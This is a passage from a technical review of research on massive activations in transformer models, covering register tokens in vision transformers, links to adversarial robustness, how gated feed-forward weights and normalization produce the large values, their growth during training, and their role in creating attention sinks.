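MAE ViT-L had no massive activations, and neither did the smaller MAE ViT-B or DINOv2 ViT-S. MAE's fill-in training task is the closest of the three to ESM-2's. Three image models are too few to determine how much the task matters, but they do show that bidirectional attention doesn't guarantee massive activations.

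Sun and colleagues then changed the two largest activations in CLIP at layer 13 and measured how well the model labeled images from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. Accuracy dropped significantly when they set both activations to zero, but barely changed when they set them to their average values. CLIP's accuracy on this task therefore depends on the large values, but not on their small variations between images.

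### Register tokens

In 2023, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues noticed that some patches in vision transformers, mostly in plain background areas, have unusually large activation vectors. They suggested that the model reuses these patches to store information about the whole image. To address this, they added a few learned tokens, called registers, that don't correspond to any part of the image. Models trained with registers produced smoother attention maps.

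Sun and colleagues studied DINOv2-reg, a version of DINOv2 with four register tokens. In its largest model, ViT-G, massive activations occurred only in register 3, whatever the image. The class token's attention in the last layer also went mostly to that register.

They also tested whether registers need to carry information about the image. They averaged each register's row at every layer over 10,000 training images, then ran the model with these fixed averages in place of the real rows, so the registers could not carry information specific to the input image.

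| DINOv2-reg model | ImageNet accuracy, normal | ImageNet accuracy, fixed registers |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 81.9% | 81.7% |
| ViT-B | 84.8% | 85.0% |
| ViT-L | 86.3% | 86.2% |
| ViT-G | 87.0% | 87.0% |

Accuracy never changed by more than 0.2 percentage points. Sun and colleagues conclude that registers act as learned constants instead of summaries of the image. The evidence is strong for classification but weaker for tasks that need detail from every part of an image, such as outlining objects, where a small amount of information in the registers might matter more.

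Repeating the test on MAE models with one extra token left accuracy unchanged. But MAE ViT-L has no massive activations in its standard form, so a token can apparently serve as a constant without them. We therefore learn more from the register experiments about what registers do than about why models develop massive activations.

Research on registers also tends to measure the length of a token's whole row (its norm) rather than single activations. A row of 1,024 channels all at 10 has a norm of 320, and so does a row with one channel at 320 and the rest at zero, but only the second could contain a massive activation.

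*DINOv3* (2025), the paper on Meta's next model in the series, treats patches with large norms separately from outliers in individual channels. The large-norm patches appeared mainly in the background when Meta scaled the model up to 7 billion parameters, and adding four registers removed them.

*Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) identifies the neurons that create the large rows for these patches and edits their activations to imitate registers without retraining the model.

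### Small networks and networks without attention

In *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026), Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues report massive activations in two networks that, unlike the transformers discussed so far, have no attention. One is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a stack of fully connected layers, with residual connections, which they trained to recognize handwritten digits. The other is ResNet18, a convolutional network for images. They also trained two small vision transformers, trained a small GPT-style model on Shakespeare's text, and studied the Pythia text models.

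The largest activations reached about 15,000 in ResNet18, 6,000 in the GPT model and 2,000 in the larger vision transformer. They appeared in early layers and persisted in the MLP and the transformers, but grew gradually with each layer in ResNet18.

Fahradyan and colleagues also tested the role of residual connections by training an 8-layer MLP without them. Large values still appeared in the first layer but faded with each layer after it.

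These values may not all be the same phenomenon. Fahradyan and colleagues track the sum of the three largest activations and do not compare them with a median. In the MLP, the positions of the large values depend on which digit the image shows, so these values carry information about the input, unlike the near-constant ones in LLaMA2.

Text and image models also differ in which tokens have massive activations. Fahradyan and colleagues found large values at every token in their GPT model, in Pythia and in the Qwen2.5 and Gemma-3 families, but on the class token in the larger vision transformer. They argue that a text model needs them everywhere because it makes a prediction at every token, whereas a vision transformer predicts only from the class token. The 7B and 13B LLaMA2 models also predict at every token but have massive activations at only one or two, an exception that Fahradyan and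 colleagues acknowledge.

Their result for Qwen2.5 also seems to conflict with the finding by Sun, Canziani and colleagues that tokens after the first position rarely develop massive activations. Both results could be right if some channels in Qwen2.5 have fairly large values at every token and far larger values at the first. Under the definition used for LLaMA2, the values at the other tokens would then belong to an outlier channel rather than count as massive activations.

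### Do large values make a network more robust?

Fahradyan and colleagues propose that large activations protect a network against adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an input designed to cause a mistake. Their argument starts from the ReLU function, which many networks use as their nonlinear step. It outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged. A neuron with weights $w$ and offset $b$ therefore switches on or off where $w \cdot x + b = 0$, and the distance from an internal state $x$ to that boundary is

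$$\text{distance} = \frac{|w \cdot x + b|}{\lVert w \rVert}$$

If one entry $x_k$ is much larger than the others, the top of the fraction is roughly $|w_k x_k|$. With $x_k = 1{,}000$, $w_k = 0.1$ and $\lVert w \rVert = 1$, the boundary is about 100 units away, so a change of 1 unit can't flip the neuron. If the same is true of every neuron, the network behaves like a linear function around that input, so small changes have predictable effects.

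The proof covers fully connected ReLU networks with residual connections, and requires every neuron to have a large enough weight on the dominant entry. It doesn't cover attention or normalization. This matters for pre-norm transformers because normalization limits each entry to $\sqrt{d}$ before the learned gain, so a larger activation can't keep moving the block's input farther from the boundaries.

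Fahradyan and colleagues counted how many switching boundaries pass close to each input, a measure called local complexity. They also ran AutoAttack, a standard set of adversarial attacks, on the images or on the text models' token embeddings. During training, the largest activations grew as local complexity fell and accuracy under attack rose. In the smaller networks this happened long after ordinary accuracy had leveled off, while in Pythia-1.4B it happened relatively earlier in training.

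To test for a causal link, researchers set the largest activations in three trained models to zero and compared the result with zeroing the same number of randomly chosen activations. "Consistency" is the share of predictions that stay the same under attack, whether or not they were correct.

| Model | Change | Accuracy | Consistency | Local complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small vision transformer (ViT Tiny) | None | 71.9% | 39.8% | 47.6 |
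| | Largest 4 zeroed | 59.4% | 21.9% | 62.0 |
| | Random 4 zeroed | 71.7% | 38.8% | 47.2 |
| GPT on Shakespeare | None | 63.5% | 59.4% | 11.7 |
| | Largest 4 zeroed | 26.0% | 2.0% | 43.1 |
| | Random 4 zeroed | 63.7% | 57.3% | 11.6 |
| Pythia-160M | None | 41.2% | 6.6% | 2,483 |
| | Largest 6 zeroed | 21.1% | 1.0% | 3,256 |
| | Random 6 zeroed | 40.6% | 6.1% | 2,518 |

Zeroing the largest activations made all three models less accurate and much easier to disrupt, and brought more boundaries close to their inputs. The results fit the proposal but don't rule out other explanations. Randomly chosen activations are usually small, so zeroing them changes the hidden state far less than zeroing the largest ones. A better control would make an equally large change elsewhere. The loss of consistency could also be a side effect of general damage, since accuracy fell sharply even without an attack.

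Fahradyan and colleagues removed batch normalization from ResNet18 because earlier work had found that it prevents the late rise in robustness. The large values might therefore not appear in the usual ResNet18, which includes batch normalization.

They also trained every network except the MLP without weight decay, a common technique that keeps a network's weights small. Sun, Canziani and colleagues tested the effect of weight decay in their own 7-billion-parameter text model. Without it, the model's largest activation was 12,275, compared with 3,818 with it, and perplexity was slightly worse. The lack of weight decay may therefore explain some of the very large values in the small networks.

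## How do massive activations arise?

Researchers understand fairly well how a trained text model produces activations in the thousands. A few rows of weights in one early feed-forward block are mostly responsible, and changing those weights removes the large activations. It is less clear why training creates such weights.

### From one block to the whole network

The feed-forward blocks in LLaMA, Qwen and Mistral models are gated, which means that they multiply two transformed copies of the input together:

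$$\mathrm{FF}(x) = W_{\text{down}}\,z, \qquad z = \mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\,x) \odot (W_{\text{up}}\,x)$$

SiLU is a smooth function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and maps large negative ones to nearly zero. The vector $z$ is the block's intermediate state, which has 14,336 entries in LLaMA-3-8B, compared with 4,096 channels in the hidden state.

Oh, Shin and Oh (2024), in *House of Cards*, followed the start token through the early layers of LLaMA-3-8B and recorded every intermediate result:

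1. The token enters layer 2 with ordinary values, and the attention block adds nothing unusual.
2. In the feed-forward block, a few entries of $z$ become extremely large.
3. $W_{\text{down}}$ turns those entries into massive activations in a few output channels.
4. The residual connections add this output to the hidden state and carry it through the later layers.

Each entry of $z$ depends on one row of $W_{\text{gate}}$ and one row of $W_{\text{up}}$. Oh and colleagues call the rows that produce the $k$ largest entries of $z$ when the input is the start token the "top-$k$ massive weights". With $k = 5$, LLaMA-3-8B has $2 \times 5 \times 4{,}096 = 40{,}960$ massive weights, about 0.0005% of its parameters.

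They then ran two opposite tests on that layer. One test set the top five rows of both matrices to zero, and the other set all the remaining rows to zero. The table gives average perplexity on three text collections and average accuracy on five sets of questions, where guessing would score about 40%.

| Model | Change to one layer | Perplexity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | None | 8.2 | 73.0% |
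| | Top 5 rows zeroed | 122.7 | 39.4% |
| | All other rows zeroed | 21.0 | 71.0% |
| LLaMA-3-70B | None | 5.4 | 80.1% |
| | Top 5 rows zeroed | 7,707 | 38.9% |
| | All other rows zeroed | 6.9 | 59.4% |
| LLaMA-3.1-405B | None | 3.6 | 81.3% |
| | Top 5 rows zeroed | 1,135 | 38.1% |
| | All other rows zeroed | 5.8 | 76.4% |

Zeroing five rows reduced all three models to chance accuracy, while zeroing thousands of others did much less damage. Oh and colleagues conclude that pretraining focuses mainly on the massive weights. The results fit a simpler explanation equally well, that a large model can work without most of one feed-forward block but not without the large value this block supplies to every later layer. In the LLaMA models with up to 13 billion parameters, keeping a single row nearly restored normal accuracy.

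Other model families were less sensitive. Zeroing harmed Phi-3-medium less than the smaller Phi-3-mini. Oh and colleagues zeroed both matrices entirely in Gemma-2 without a noticeable loss. Gemma-2 normalizes each block's output before adding it to the hidden state, so a huge entry in $z$ can't pass through at full size.

### Moving the start token

Oh and colleagues also inserted the start token at different places in a short text to test whether a token's identity or its position triggers massive activations, and found that the answer depends on the model.

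| Model | No start token | Start token first | Start token after the first period |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | First word, first period | Start token, first period | First word, first period |
| LLaMA-3-8B | First word | Start token | First word, start token |
| Mistral-7B | First period | Start token | First period, start token |
| Gemma-2-2B | None | Start token | Start token |

In LLaMA2-7B, the start token's massive activations depend only on its position, and it has none when it comes later in the sequence. In Gemma-2-2B they depend only on the token's identity, and in LLaMA-3-8B they depend on both.

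Causal attention explains part of the last column. A token inserted after the period can't change the period's row, so the period in Mistral-7B had to keep its massive activations. The start token also gets them, which causal attention doesn't guarantee. When the start token comes first, the period in Mistral-7B loses its massive activations, presumably because it now attends to the start token, which changes its row before layer 2's feed-forward block.

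The result for Mistral-7B without a start token differs from that of the original 2024 study, which listed the first token as well as punctuation. Oh and colleagues show one example text for each model, so the choice of text could explain the difference.

### What the block responds to

Gating helps to explain how a block can turn moderate inputs into enormous outputs. If SiLU left its input unchanged, each output channel $k$ would be a quadratic function of the input row. Sun, Canziani and colleagues show that in LLaMA2-7B, for the channels with massive activations, one term dominates this function:

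$$\mathrm{FF}(x)_k \approx x^\top S_k\,x \approx \lambda_k\,(s \cdot x)^2 = \lambda_k\,d\,\cos^2\theta$$

Here $S_k$ is a matrix computed from the block's weights, $\lambda_k$ is its dominant eigenvalue, $s$ is the direction of the corresponding eigenvector, and $\theta$ is the angle between $s$ and the input row. The last step holds because normalization fixes the row's length at $\sqrt{d}$, if the learned gain is treated as part of the weights. A row whose cosine with $s$ is 0.5 produces 100 times the output of a row whose cosine is 0.05.

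The direction $s$ is nearly the same for all the affected channels, so a row that points along $s$ produces large values in all of them, in proportions set by the $\lambda_k$. This explains why massive activations appear in the same few channels with nearly fixed ratios.

Mao and colleagues checked the assumption about SiLU in six models and found it roughly true only in LLaMA2-7B. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, SiLU shrinks its input to 16% of the original length. Their own explanation requires only that one channel $i$ of the normalized input has a large value $x$. As $x$ grows, SiLU passes some entries of the intermediate state and blocks the rest. Each entry that passes is a product of two numbers that both grow in proportion to $x$, so the output approaches $x^2 y^*$, where $y^*$ depends only on the weights.

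In LLaMA-3.2-1B, the channel is number 894. In one example, the first token had a value of 8.8 in that channel and values below 2 in magnitude in all the others. To test whether the channel matters, Mao and colleagues fed the block random numbers, with the largest moved into channel 894. The output had massive activations, but not when they moved the same number into channel 0 or 1742 instead.

They also overwrote channel 894 for the first token of ten real sentences. Setting it to −25 removed the massive activations and reduced the average attention to that token in the next layer from 0.89 to about 0.46. But attention stayed near 0.89 for every value from −2.5 upward, including zero. A large value in this channel is therefore enough to produce massive activations, but the attention sink doesn't seem to require a large value there.

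Researchers traced massive activations to the same weights using two different methods. Oh and colleagues ranked intermediate entries by their size on the start token, and the top two in LLaMA2-7B were 7890 and 10411. Mao and colleagues calculated from the weights which entries should dominate and found the same two. The two methods also gave matching results, entries 2427 and 198, for LLaMA-3-8B and a DeepSeek model built on LLaMA3.1-8B, both times in layer 2. Layer 2 is therefore a more likely origin in the LLaMA-3 family than layer 6, which Shi and colleagues report for LLaMA3.1-8B.

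### Normalization and the emergence layer

Shi and colleagues argue that the normalization step before the feed-forward block also contributes to massive activations. They call the layer where massive activations first appear the "Massive Emergence Layer" and study it mainly in Qwen3-4B, where it is layer 7.

Before layer 7, the first token's normalized row is about as long as the other tokens' rows. At layer 7, it is much longer. RMSNorm gives every row the same root mean square before it applies the learned gains, so the extra length must come from the gains. Consistent with this, the measured share of the first token's squared magnitude in the channels with the largest gains is unusually large.

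For the feed-forward block, Shi and colleagues measured how far a few entries dominate a vector $v$:

$$C(v) = \sum_i \left(\frac{v_i^2}{\sum_j v_j^2}\right)^2$$

This measure equals 1 when a single entry is nonzero and $1/d$ when all $d$ entries have the same magnitude. They calculated it after each of the block's three matrix steps. Layer 7 was the only layer where the gap between the first token and the others peaked at all three steps. This fits the single-channel account, in which a concentrated input leads to an even more concentrated output.

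The length of the first token's row then stays stable through the middle layers, and its direction is nearly the same across layers and across very different inputs. The constant direction adds less evidence than it might seem to, because any model with large, steady values in fixed channels will show it. For example, if two rows of 2,560 channels both have 1,000 in the same channel and unrelated values around 0.3 elsewhere, their cosine similarity is above 0.999.

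Shi and colleagues also removed each component from layer 7 in turn. Without normalization, the massive activations remained but were much smaller. Without the feed-forward block, large values still appeared in the middle layers but faded in deeper ones. They conclude that the feed-forward block generates and sustains the massive activations, and that normalization sets their scale.

The second result is hard to explain if layer 7's feed-forward block is the only source of large values, because then none should appear. Other layers may be able to produce weaker versions. Removing normalization is also an imprecise test, because it changes the scale of the block's entire input, and a gated block's output depends roughly on the square of that scale.

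### Growth during training

Massive activations are absent from an untrained network. Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues measured how they developed in nine Pythia models, using at least 27 saved checkpoints per layer over 143,000 training steps. They tracked the ratio of the largest activation to the median and found two common patterns. In the middle layers, the ratio usually kept rising until the end of training, but at a slowing rate. In the first few and last few layers, it peaked early and then declined.

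One formula describes both patterns:

$$f(t) = A\,e^{-\lambda x_t}\log(x_t) + K, \qquad x_t = \gamma t + t_0$$

Here $t$ is the training step and $f(t)$ is the ratio in one layer. The logarithm produces the rise and the exponential produces the decline. Each layer has its own five fitted parameters. Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues then tried to predict these parameters from features of the model's design, such as depth, width, number of attention heads and the layer's relative position. The last column shows the best test result among five prediction methods, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

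| Parameter | Role in the curve | Best test $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| $K$ | Level the ratio approaches after unlimited training | 0.847 |
| $\lambda$ | Rate of decay | 0.664 |
| $A$ | Height of the rise | 0.476 |
| $t_0$ | Offset in time | 0.447 |
| $\gamma$ | Conversion from training steps to the curve's time scale | 0.056 |

The curve fits well, with an average $R^2$ of 0.984 over 188 layers. Averages for individual models range from 0.931 for Pythia-14M to 0.996 for Pythia-1.4B, and four of the nine models exceed 0.99. These figures show that growth is smooth but are weak evidence about its cause, because a curve with five parameters can fit many smooth series. The study does not explain why this formula works.

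The near-zero score for $\gamma$ is a serious gap, because $\gamma$ strongly affects when the ratio peaks. Setting the slope of the curve to zero gives $x \log x = 1/\lambda$, and therefore

$$t_{\text{peak}} = \frac{e^{W(1/\lambda)} - t_0}{\gamma}$$

where $W$ is the Lambert function, the inverse of $u e^u$. With $\lambda = 0.1$, $t_0 = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.0001$, the peak comes at about step 47,000. With a quarter of that $\gamma$ it would come at about step 189,000, after Pythia's training has ended. Architecture therefore predicts the eventual level of the ratio much better than the timing of its peak.

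Even the score for $K$ probably overstates how well the method would predict $K$ for a new model design. The 188 layers come from only nine related models, so a random split would put layers from the same model in both the training and test sets. The strongest predictor of $K$ was the number of attention heads relative to the hidden size, and fewer heads went with a higher $K$. Nobody varied the number of heads alone, so this is a correlation within one model family.

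### Weight decay and the optimizer

To look for the cause of the peak, McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, trained small models from scratch, mainly one with 51 million parameters, and changed the weight decay during training. When they continued training from a checkpoint near the peak without weight decay, the median activation kept growing. With weight decay, it fell by 11% at a constant learning rate and by 18% under the normal schedule, which lowers the learning rate over time.

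Stronger weight decay also made the massive activation peak earlier and lower, with a height roughly proportional to $1/\sqrt{\lambda_{\text{wd}}}$, where $\lambda_{\text{wd}}$ is the decay coefficient. Without decay, there was no peak during the 40,000 steps. These interventions show that weight decay is a cause of the switch from growth to decline in overall scale. The evidence that it causes the later decline of the largest activation itself is weaker. When the learning rate stayed constant, that activation leveled off instead of falling.

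The study also shows a weakness in using the ratio to track growth. In one layer, the largest activation peaked near step 20,000 and then declined, but the ratio rose throughout the run, reaching about 400, because the median fell faster.

Which channels become massive seems to depend on chance. McClendon and colleagues compared three Pythia-410M models that differed only in their random seed. The top three channels were 357, 130 and 966 in the first model, 110, 345 and 27 in the second, and 424, 584 and 216 in the third. In the first model, the eventual top three were already in place by about step 4,000.

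The optimizer, which turns gradients into weight updates, also matters. A gradient measures how the training loss would change if a weight changed slightly. AdamW, the optimizer in these experiments, divides each gradient by a running estimate of its usual size, so a small but steady gradient can have a large effect. McClendon and colleagues found that the raw gradients supporting the large channels were about 100 times too weak to offset weight decay, but AdamW's adjustment made them strong enough. They could not explain why some of these channels survived to the end of training while others collapsed.

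### The gradient-sink argument

Under pre-norm, making an already large row even larger hardly changes what the next block computes. Chen and Yao (2026), in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, therefore look for a benefit during training, when gradients travel backward through the network.

It starts with the attention sink. If $g_t$ is the gradient at an attention head's output for token $t$, and $a_{ts}$ is the weight that $t$ gives to token $s$, the gradient for the value vector $v_s$ is

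$$\nabla_{v_s}\mathcal{L} = \sum_t a_{ts}\,g_t$$

A token that receives attention from many others therefore collects gradients from all of them. Suppose each token in a text of 1,000 puts half its attention on the first token. The attention weights on the first token then add up to about 500, while those on each of the other tokens add up to about 0.5 on average. Any component the gradients $g_t$ share will be about 1,000 times larger at the first token. Chen and Yao call this concentration a "gradient sink". The equation is exact, but the size of the effect depends on how much the gradients point in the same direction, because unrelated gradients partly cancel.

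Chen and Yao measured gradients in two LLaMA-style models that they trained from scratch, with about 0.1 and 0.3 billion parameters. The value gradients spiked at the first token throughout training, and the key gradients had a smaller spike. The query gradient there was exactly zero because, under a causal mask, the first token can attend only to itself, so changing its query has no effect.

Next comes normalization. For an RMSNorm step with input $x$, output $y$ and gains $\gamma$,

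$$\lVert \nabla_x \mathcal{L} \rVert \le \frac{\lVert \gamma \rVert_\infty}{\mathrm{rms}(x)}\,\lVert \nabla_y \mathcal{L} \rVert$$

where $\lVert\gamma\rVert_\infty$ is the largest gain. Making a row ten times larger lowers this limit on its gradient tenfold. In the trained models, the gradient did shrink almost in inverse proportion to the size of the row. That confirms the mathematics of normalization, but doesn't show that the rows grew large for this reason.

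McClendon and colleagues tested the same relation by removing large channels one at a time. The product of the row's root mean square and its gradient stayed nearly constant, between 0.89 and 0.95. But removing the largest channel changed the root mean square by only about 5%, so the product would have stayed in a similar range even if the gradient hadn't changed. They also point out that the inequality gives a minimum row size for holding the gradient below a given level but no maximum, so it can't explain why massive activations peak and decline.

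The last step is the causal claim that massive activations grow in response to the concentrated gradient. If so, weakening the gradient should shrink them even while the attention sink remains. Chen and Yao tested this by training new models with a change they call V-scale, which replaces each value vector $v$ with

$$\hat v = \frac{\lVert v \rVert^2}{\lVert v \rVert^2 + C}\,v$$

where $C$ is a learned constant for each head. Long vectors pass almost unchanged and short ones shrink. Sink tokens usually have short value vectors, so V-scale mainly weakens the gradients that reach them. The attention sinks remained strong, the first token's hidden state became clearly smaller, and validation loss improved slightly.

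This is the best evidence for the argument, but V-scale also shrinks a short value vector in the forward pass, by the same factor as most of its gradient. Some researchers think that heads use sinks to add almost nothing to the hidden state, and V-scale gives a head an easier way to do that. Massive activations might shrink because the model can produce tiny value vectors without them. A cleaner experiment would reduce only the gradient. Chen and Yao also measured the length of whole rows instead of applying the usual definition of a massive activation.

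*Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) reports a related result for gated attention, which multiplies a head's output by a learned factor. In Pythia-410M, the gate reduced massive activations and value gradients, but it also reduced attention to the first token, so this result doesn't separate the effect of the gradient from the effect of the sink.

The gradient-sink argument concerns only training, so it is compatible with massive activations emerging before attention sinks within a forward pass. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) finds that massive activations emerge two layers before sinks in GPT-2, one layer before them in a Pythia model and at the same layer in a LLaMA model. A trained model can use massive activations to create sinks even if sinks encouraged their growth during training.

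### Premises and types of evidence

| Explanation | Premises | Evidence from intervention | Evidence from correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Massive weights (Oh and colleagues) | Residual connections that add block outputs at full size; a start token to identify the weights | Zeroing rows; moving the start token | Tracing where large values first appear |
| Single input channel (Mao and colleagues) | Pre-norm; gated feed-forward block | Overwriting the channel | None needed for the main claim |
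| Emergence layer (Shi and colleagues) | Pre-norm with learned gains; gated feed-forward block | Removing each component in one model | Match between gains and the first token's row; stable length and direction |
| Growth curve (Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues) | None about the mechanism | None | Curve fits; predictions from architecture |
| Gradient sink (Chen and Yao) | Causal mask; attention sink; pre-norm | Training with V-scale | Gradient spikes; smaller gradients in larger rows |

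Massive activations do not require all of these premises. GPT-2 has them with ordinary, ungated feed-forward blocks, whose output grows in proportion to a large input rather than with its square, as in gated blocks. Qwen3 does not need a start token to produce them, and the image models CLIP and DINOv2 have them without a causal mask.

Pre-norm seems harder to do without: Sun, Canziani and colleagues could suppress massive activations by changing the normalization, while attention sinks remained.

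The gradient-sink argument may depend less on the causal mask than the paper suggests. The value gradient at token $s$ sums contributions from the tokens that attend to $s$, with or without a mask. The mask makes the first token the natural place for gradients to collect, but in a bidirectional model such as ESM-2 they could collect at any token that much of the sequence attends to.

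## What do massive activations do, and does a model need them?

Setting four activations to zero stops LLaMA2-7B from making useful predictions. Sun and colleagues did this only in the output of layer 2, where the massive activations first appear, and let the remaining layers compute as usual. In a second test, they replaced the same activations with their averages over 100 text sequences. They also ran both tests on LLaMA2-13B, at layer 4. The table gives perplexity on a set of Wikipedia articles and average accuracy on five sets of questions, where guessing would score about 40%.

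| Model | Change to massive activations | Perplexity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | None | 5.47 | 68.95% |
| | Set to zero | Infinite | 36.75% |
| | Set to average | 5.47 | 68.94% |
| LLaMA2-13B | None | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| | Set to zero | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| | Set to average | 4.88 | 71.92% |

As a control, Sun and colleagues zeroed the same number of activations of about median size, which had no effect. That control is weak, because a value of 0.2 is already close to zero. The contrast between zeroing and mean replacement is more informative. Each massive activation can be written as

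$$x = \bar{x} + \delta$$

where $\bar{x}$ is its average over many inputs and $\delta$ is the deviation for the current input. Zeroing removes both parts, while mean replacement removes only $\delta$. Since removing $\delta$ costs almost nothing, the part that matters must be $\bar{x}$, which is the same for every input. It works like the constant $b$ in a linear function $Wx + b$, which engineers call a bias. The same two changes gave the same pattern in the image model CLIP.

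The infinite perplexity is probably a numerical overflow. When Owen and colleagues repeated the test on LLaMA2-7B with a start token, perplexity rose from 5.13 to 8,977. That is still a collapse, since guessing evenly among the model's 32,000 tokens would give a perplexity of 32,000.

### How normalization makes the row nearly constant

Suppose a token's row has one entry at 2,000 and the other 4,095 at 0.2 when it reaches a pre-norm block. Its root mean square is

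$$\sqrt{\frac{2000^2 + 4095 \times 0.2^2}{4096}} \approx 31.25$$

Before applying its learned gains, normalization therefore turns the 2,000 into 64 and each 0.2 into about 0.006. Zeroing the large entry drops the root mean square to 0.2, so each of the other 4,095 entries becomes 1. These inputs to the next block are then about 156 times larger, which may be why the damage is so severe.

The same arithmetic shows why mean replacement is harmless. The largest activation in LLaMA2-7B has a standard deviation of 141 across inputs, about 700 times the median activation. But raising the 2,000 in the example by the same proportion, to 2,110, leaves its normalized value at 64 and shrinks the others from 0.0064 to 0.0061.

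The attention block then multiplies the normalized row by its query, key and value matrices. If the weights have a typical size $w$ and random signs, the large entry contributes about $64w$ to each number in the token's key, and the other 4,095 entries together contribute about $0.4w$. The key is then almost the same whatever the token is, and so is the value vector. Sun, Canziani and colleagues write the key of such a token $s$ as

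$$k_s \approx \sum_{c \in \mathcal{C}} \tilde{h}_c\, w_c$$

where $\mathcal{C}$ is the set of channels with massive activations, $\tilde{h}_c$ is the normalized value in channel $c$, and $w_c$ is the row of the key matrix for that channel. In LLaMA2-7B, tokens that differ before the massive activations appear have nearly identical directions afterward, with cosine similarities close to 1.

### From a constant key to an attention sink

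Engineers first encountered attention sinks while trying to run text models on endless streams of text. A model stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in a cache, and a simple way to save memory is to drop the oldest. According to *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026), perplexity jumped by orders of magnitude once the first few tokens left the cache, and keeping four of them brought it back down. Those tokens carried almost no meaning, so the model was using them for something other than their meaning.

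Sun and colleagues linked attention sinks to massive activations. In LLaMA2-7B, attention concentrates on the first token and the first period or newline from layer 3 onward, immediately after their massive activations appear. These tokens tend to have slightly positive attention scores, while many other tokens have negative ones. Softmax turns a modest gap in scores into a large gap in weights. For example, a token with a score of 1 gets about 80% of the weight if the other 99 tokens each score −5.

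Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that attention heads develop sinks when the queries of ordinary tokens are closer to the constant key than to the keys of other ordinary tokens. In other heads, the queries are closer to the ordinary keys or about equally far from both, and attention depends on the content of the text.

Sun and colleagues then separated the attention output for token $i$ into two parts:

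$$o_i = \sum_{j \in \mathcal{S}} a_{ij} v_j + \sum_{j \notin \mathcal{S}} a_{ij} v_j$$

where $\mathcal{S}$ contains the tokens with massive activations. For the prompt "Summer is warm. Winter is cold.", these are "Summer" and the first period. The first sum was nearly identical for every token, and the pattern looked much the same for four other prompts at layers 3, 15 and 30. The sinks therefore add an almost fixed vector to each token's attention output, as a bias term would.

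Other researchers describe the sink as an off switch, because its value vector is usually short. With a single sink $s$, the output is

$$o_i = a_{is} v_s + (1 - a_{is})\,\bar{v}_i$$

where $\bar{v}_i$ is the weighted average of the other tokens' values. If $v_s$ is close to zero, raising $a_{is}$ from 0.5 to 0.9 cuts the contribution of all the other tokens from a half to a tenth. The weight depends on token $i$'s query, so a constant key can support a gate that varies with the input. The bias and off-switch descriptions are compatible, and which one fits better depends on how long $v_s$ is and how much the weight varies.

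Mukhopadhyay, Saley and colleagues (2026), in *Which the Eye Fears*, offer an explanation for the short value vectors. They measured how strongly each weight matrix $A$ responds to channel $k$ with the score

$$\mathrm{era}_k = \frac{1}{1 + d\,G_{kk}/\mathrm{tr}(G)}, \qquad G = A^\top A$$

which is 0.5 for a channel with average weights and close to 1 for a channel that the matrix ignores. They took each channel's highest score across layers in three LLaMA-style models and Qwen3-1.7B. For channels with massive activations, the typical score was 0.70 to 0.78 in the value matrices but only 0.53 to 0.59 in the key matrices. A score of 0.75 means that the squared weights are a third of the average. The large values can therefore shape a token's key while adding relatively little to its value vector. The separation is not clean, because a second measure in the same study suggests that the key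 matrices partly ignore these channels too. The study also counts any channel that exceeds five times the row's median, a much looser rule than the usual one.

### Giving attention its own bias

If a model develops massive activations to create a bias in attention, supplying one directly should make them unnecessary. Sun and colleagues tested this by adding a learned key $k'$ and value $v'$ to every attention head:

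$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q, K, V; k', v') = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q\,[K^\top \;\; k']}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right)\begin{bmatrix} V \\ v'^\top \end{bmatrix}$$

The extra pair acts as a token that exists only inside the head and has no row in the hidden state. They trained three small GPT-2 models on about 2 billion tokens each: a standard one, one with a learned sink token at the start of every text, and one with the explicit biases. All three reached the same validation score of 3.04. (Sun and colleagues call this perplexity, but it is probably the loss, since GPT-2's perplexity is normally far higher.)

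Only the model with explicit biases had no massive activations. Its largest values grew gradually with depth, and most of its attention went to the extra key, even in layer 1. The model with a sink token still had massive activations, presumably because that token has a row in the hidden state and needs a distinctive key in every layer.

Three simpler designs also failed to remove massive activations. One fixed both $k'$ and $v'$ at zero, which lets a head put weight on an extra position that has a fixed score and adds nothing to the output. Another added an extra learned number to each query and key, and the third added a constant vector to the attention output. The successful design learns both $k'$ and $v'$, so a head has a learned position to attend to and a learned value to add.

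OpenAI's GPT-OSS models fall in between, because their learned sink scores have no value vectors. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found massive activations at the start token and suggest that these supply the missing bias. However, *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that massive activations disappear in GPT-OSS. Its published comparison averages hidden states over all layers, which could make values that are large in only some layers harder to see.

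### Models that survive zeroing

The LLaMA2 tests show that two trained models depend on their massive activations. Owen and colleagues ran the same tests, with a start token, on many more models. The table shows perplexity on Wikipedia articles for ten of these models.

| Model | Unchanged | Massive activations zeroed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 6.40 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | 26 million |
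| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 7.26 | 18,441 |
| OLMo-7B | 7.14 | 15,550 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 110 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 8.05 | 102 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 |
| Falcon-2-11B | 4.91 | 5.28 |
| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 |
| OPT-6.7B | 10.99 | 10.99 |

Replacing massive activations with their mean values left the perplexity of all ten models unchanged to two decimal places. Massive activations are therefore effectively constant across a wide range of models, but only some models collapse without them.

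Owen and colleagues found no reliable way to predict which models would collapse. Models whose massive activations appear abruptly, stay flat and then vanish tend to degrade most, but Gemma-7B does not follow this pattern and degrades more than any other model in the table.

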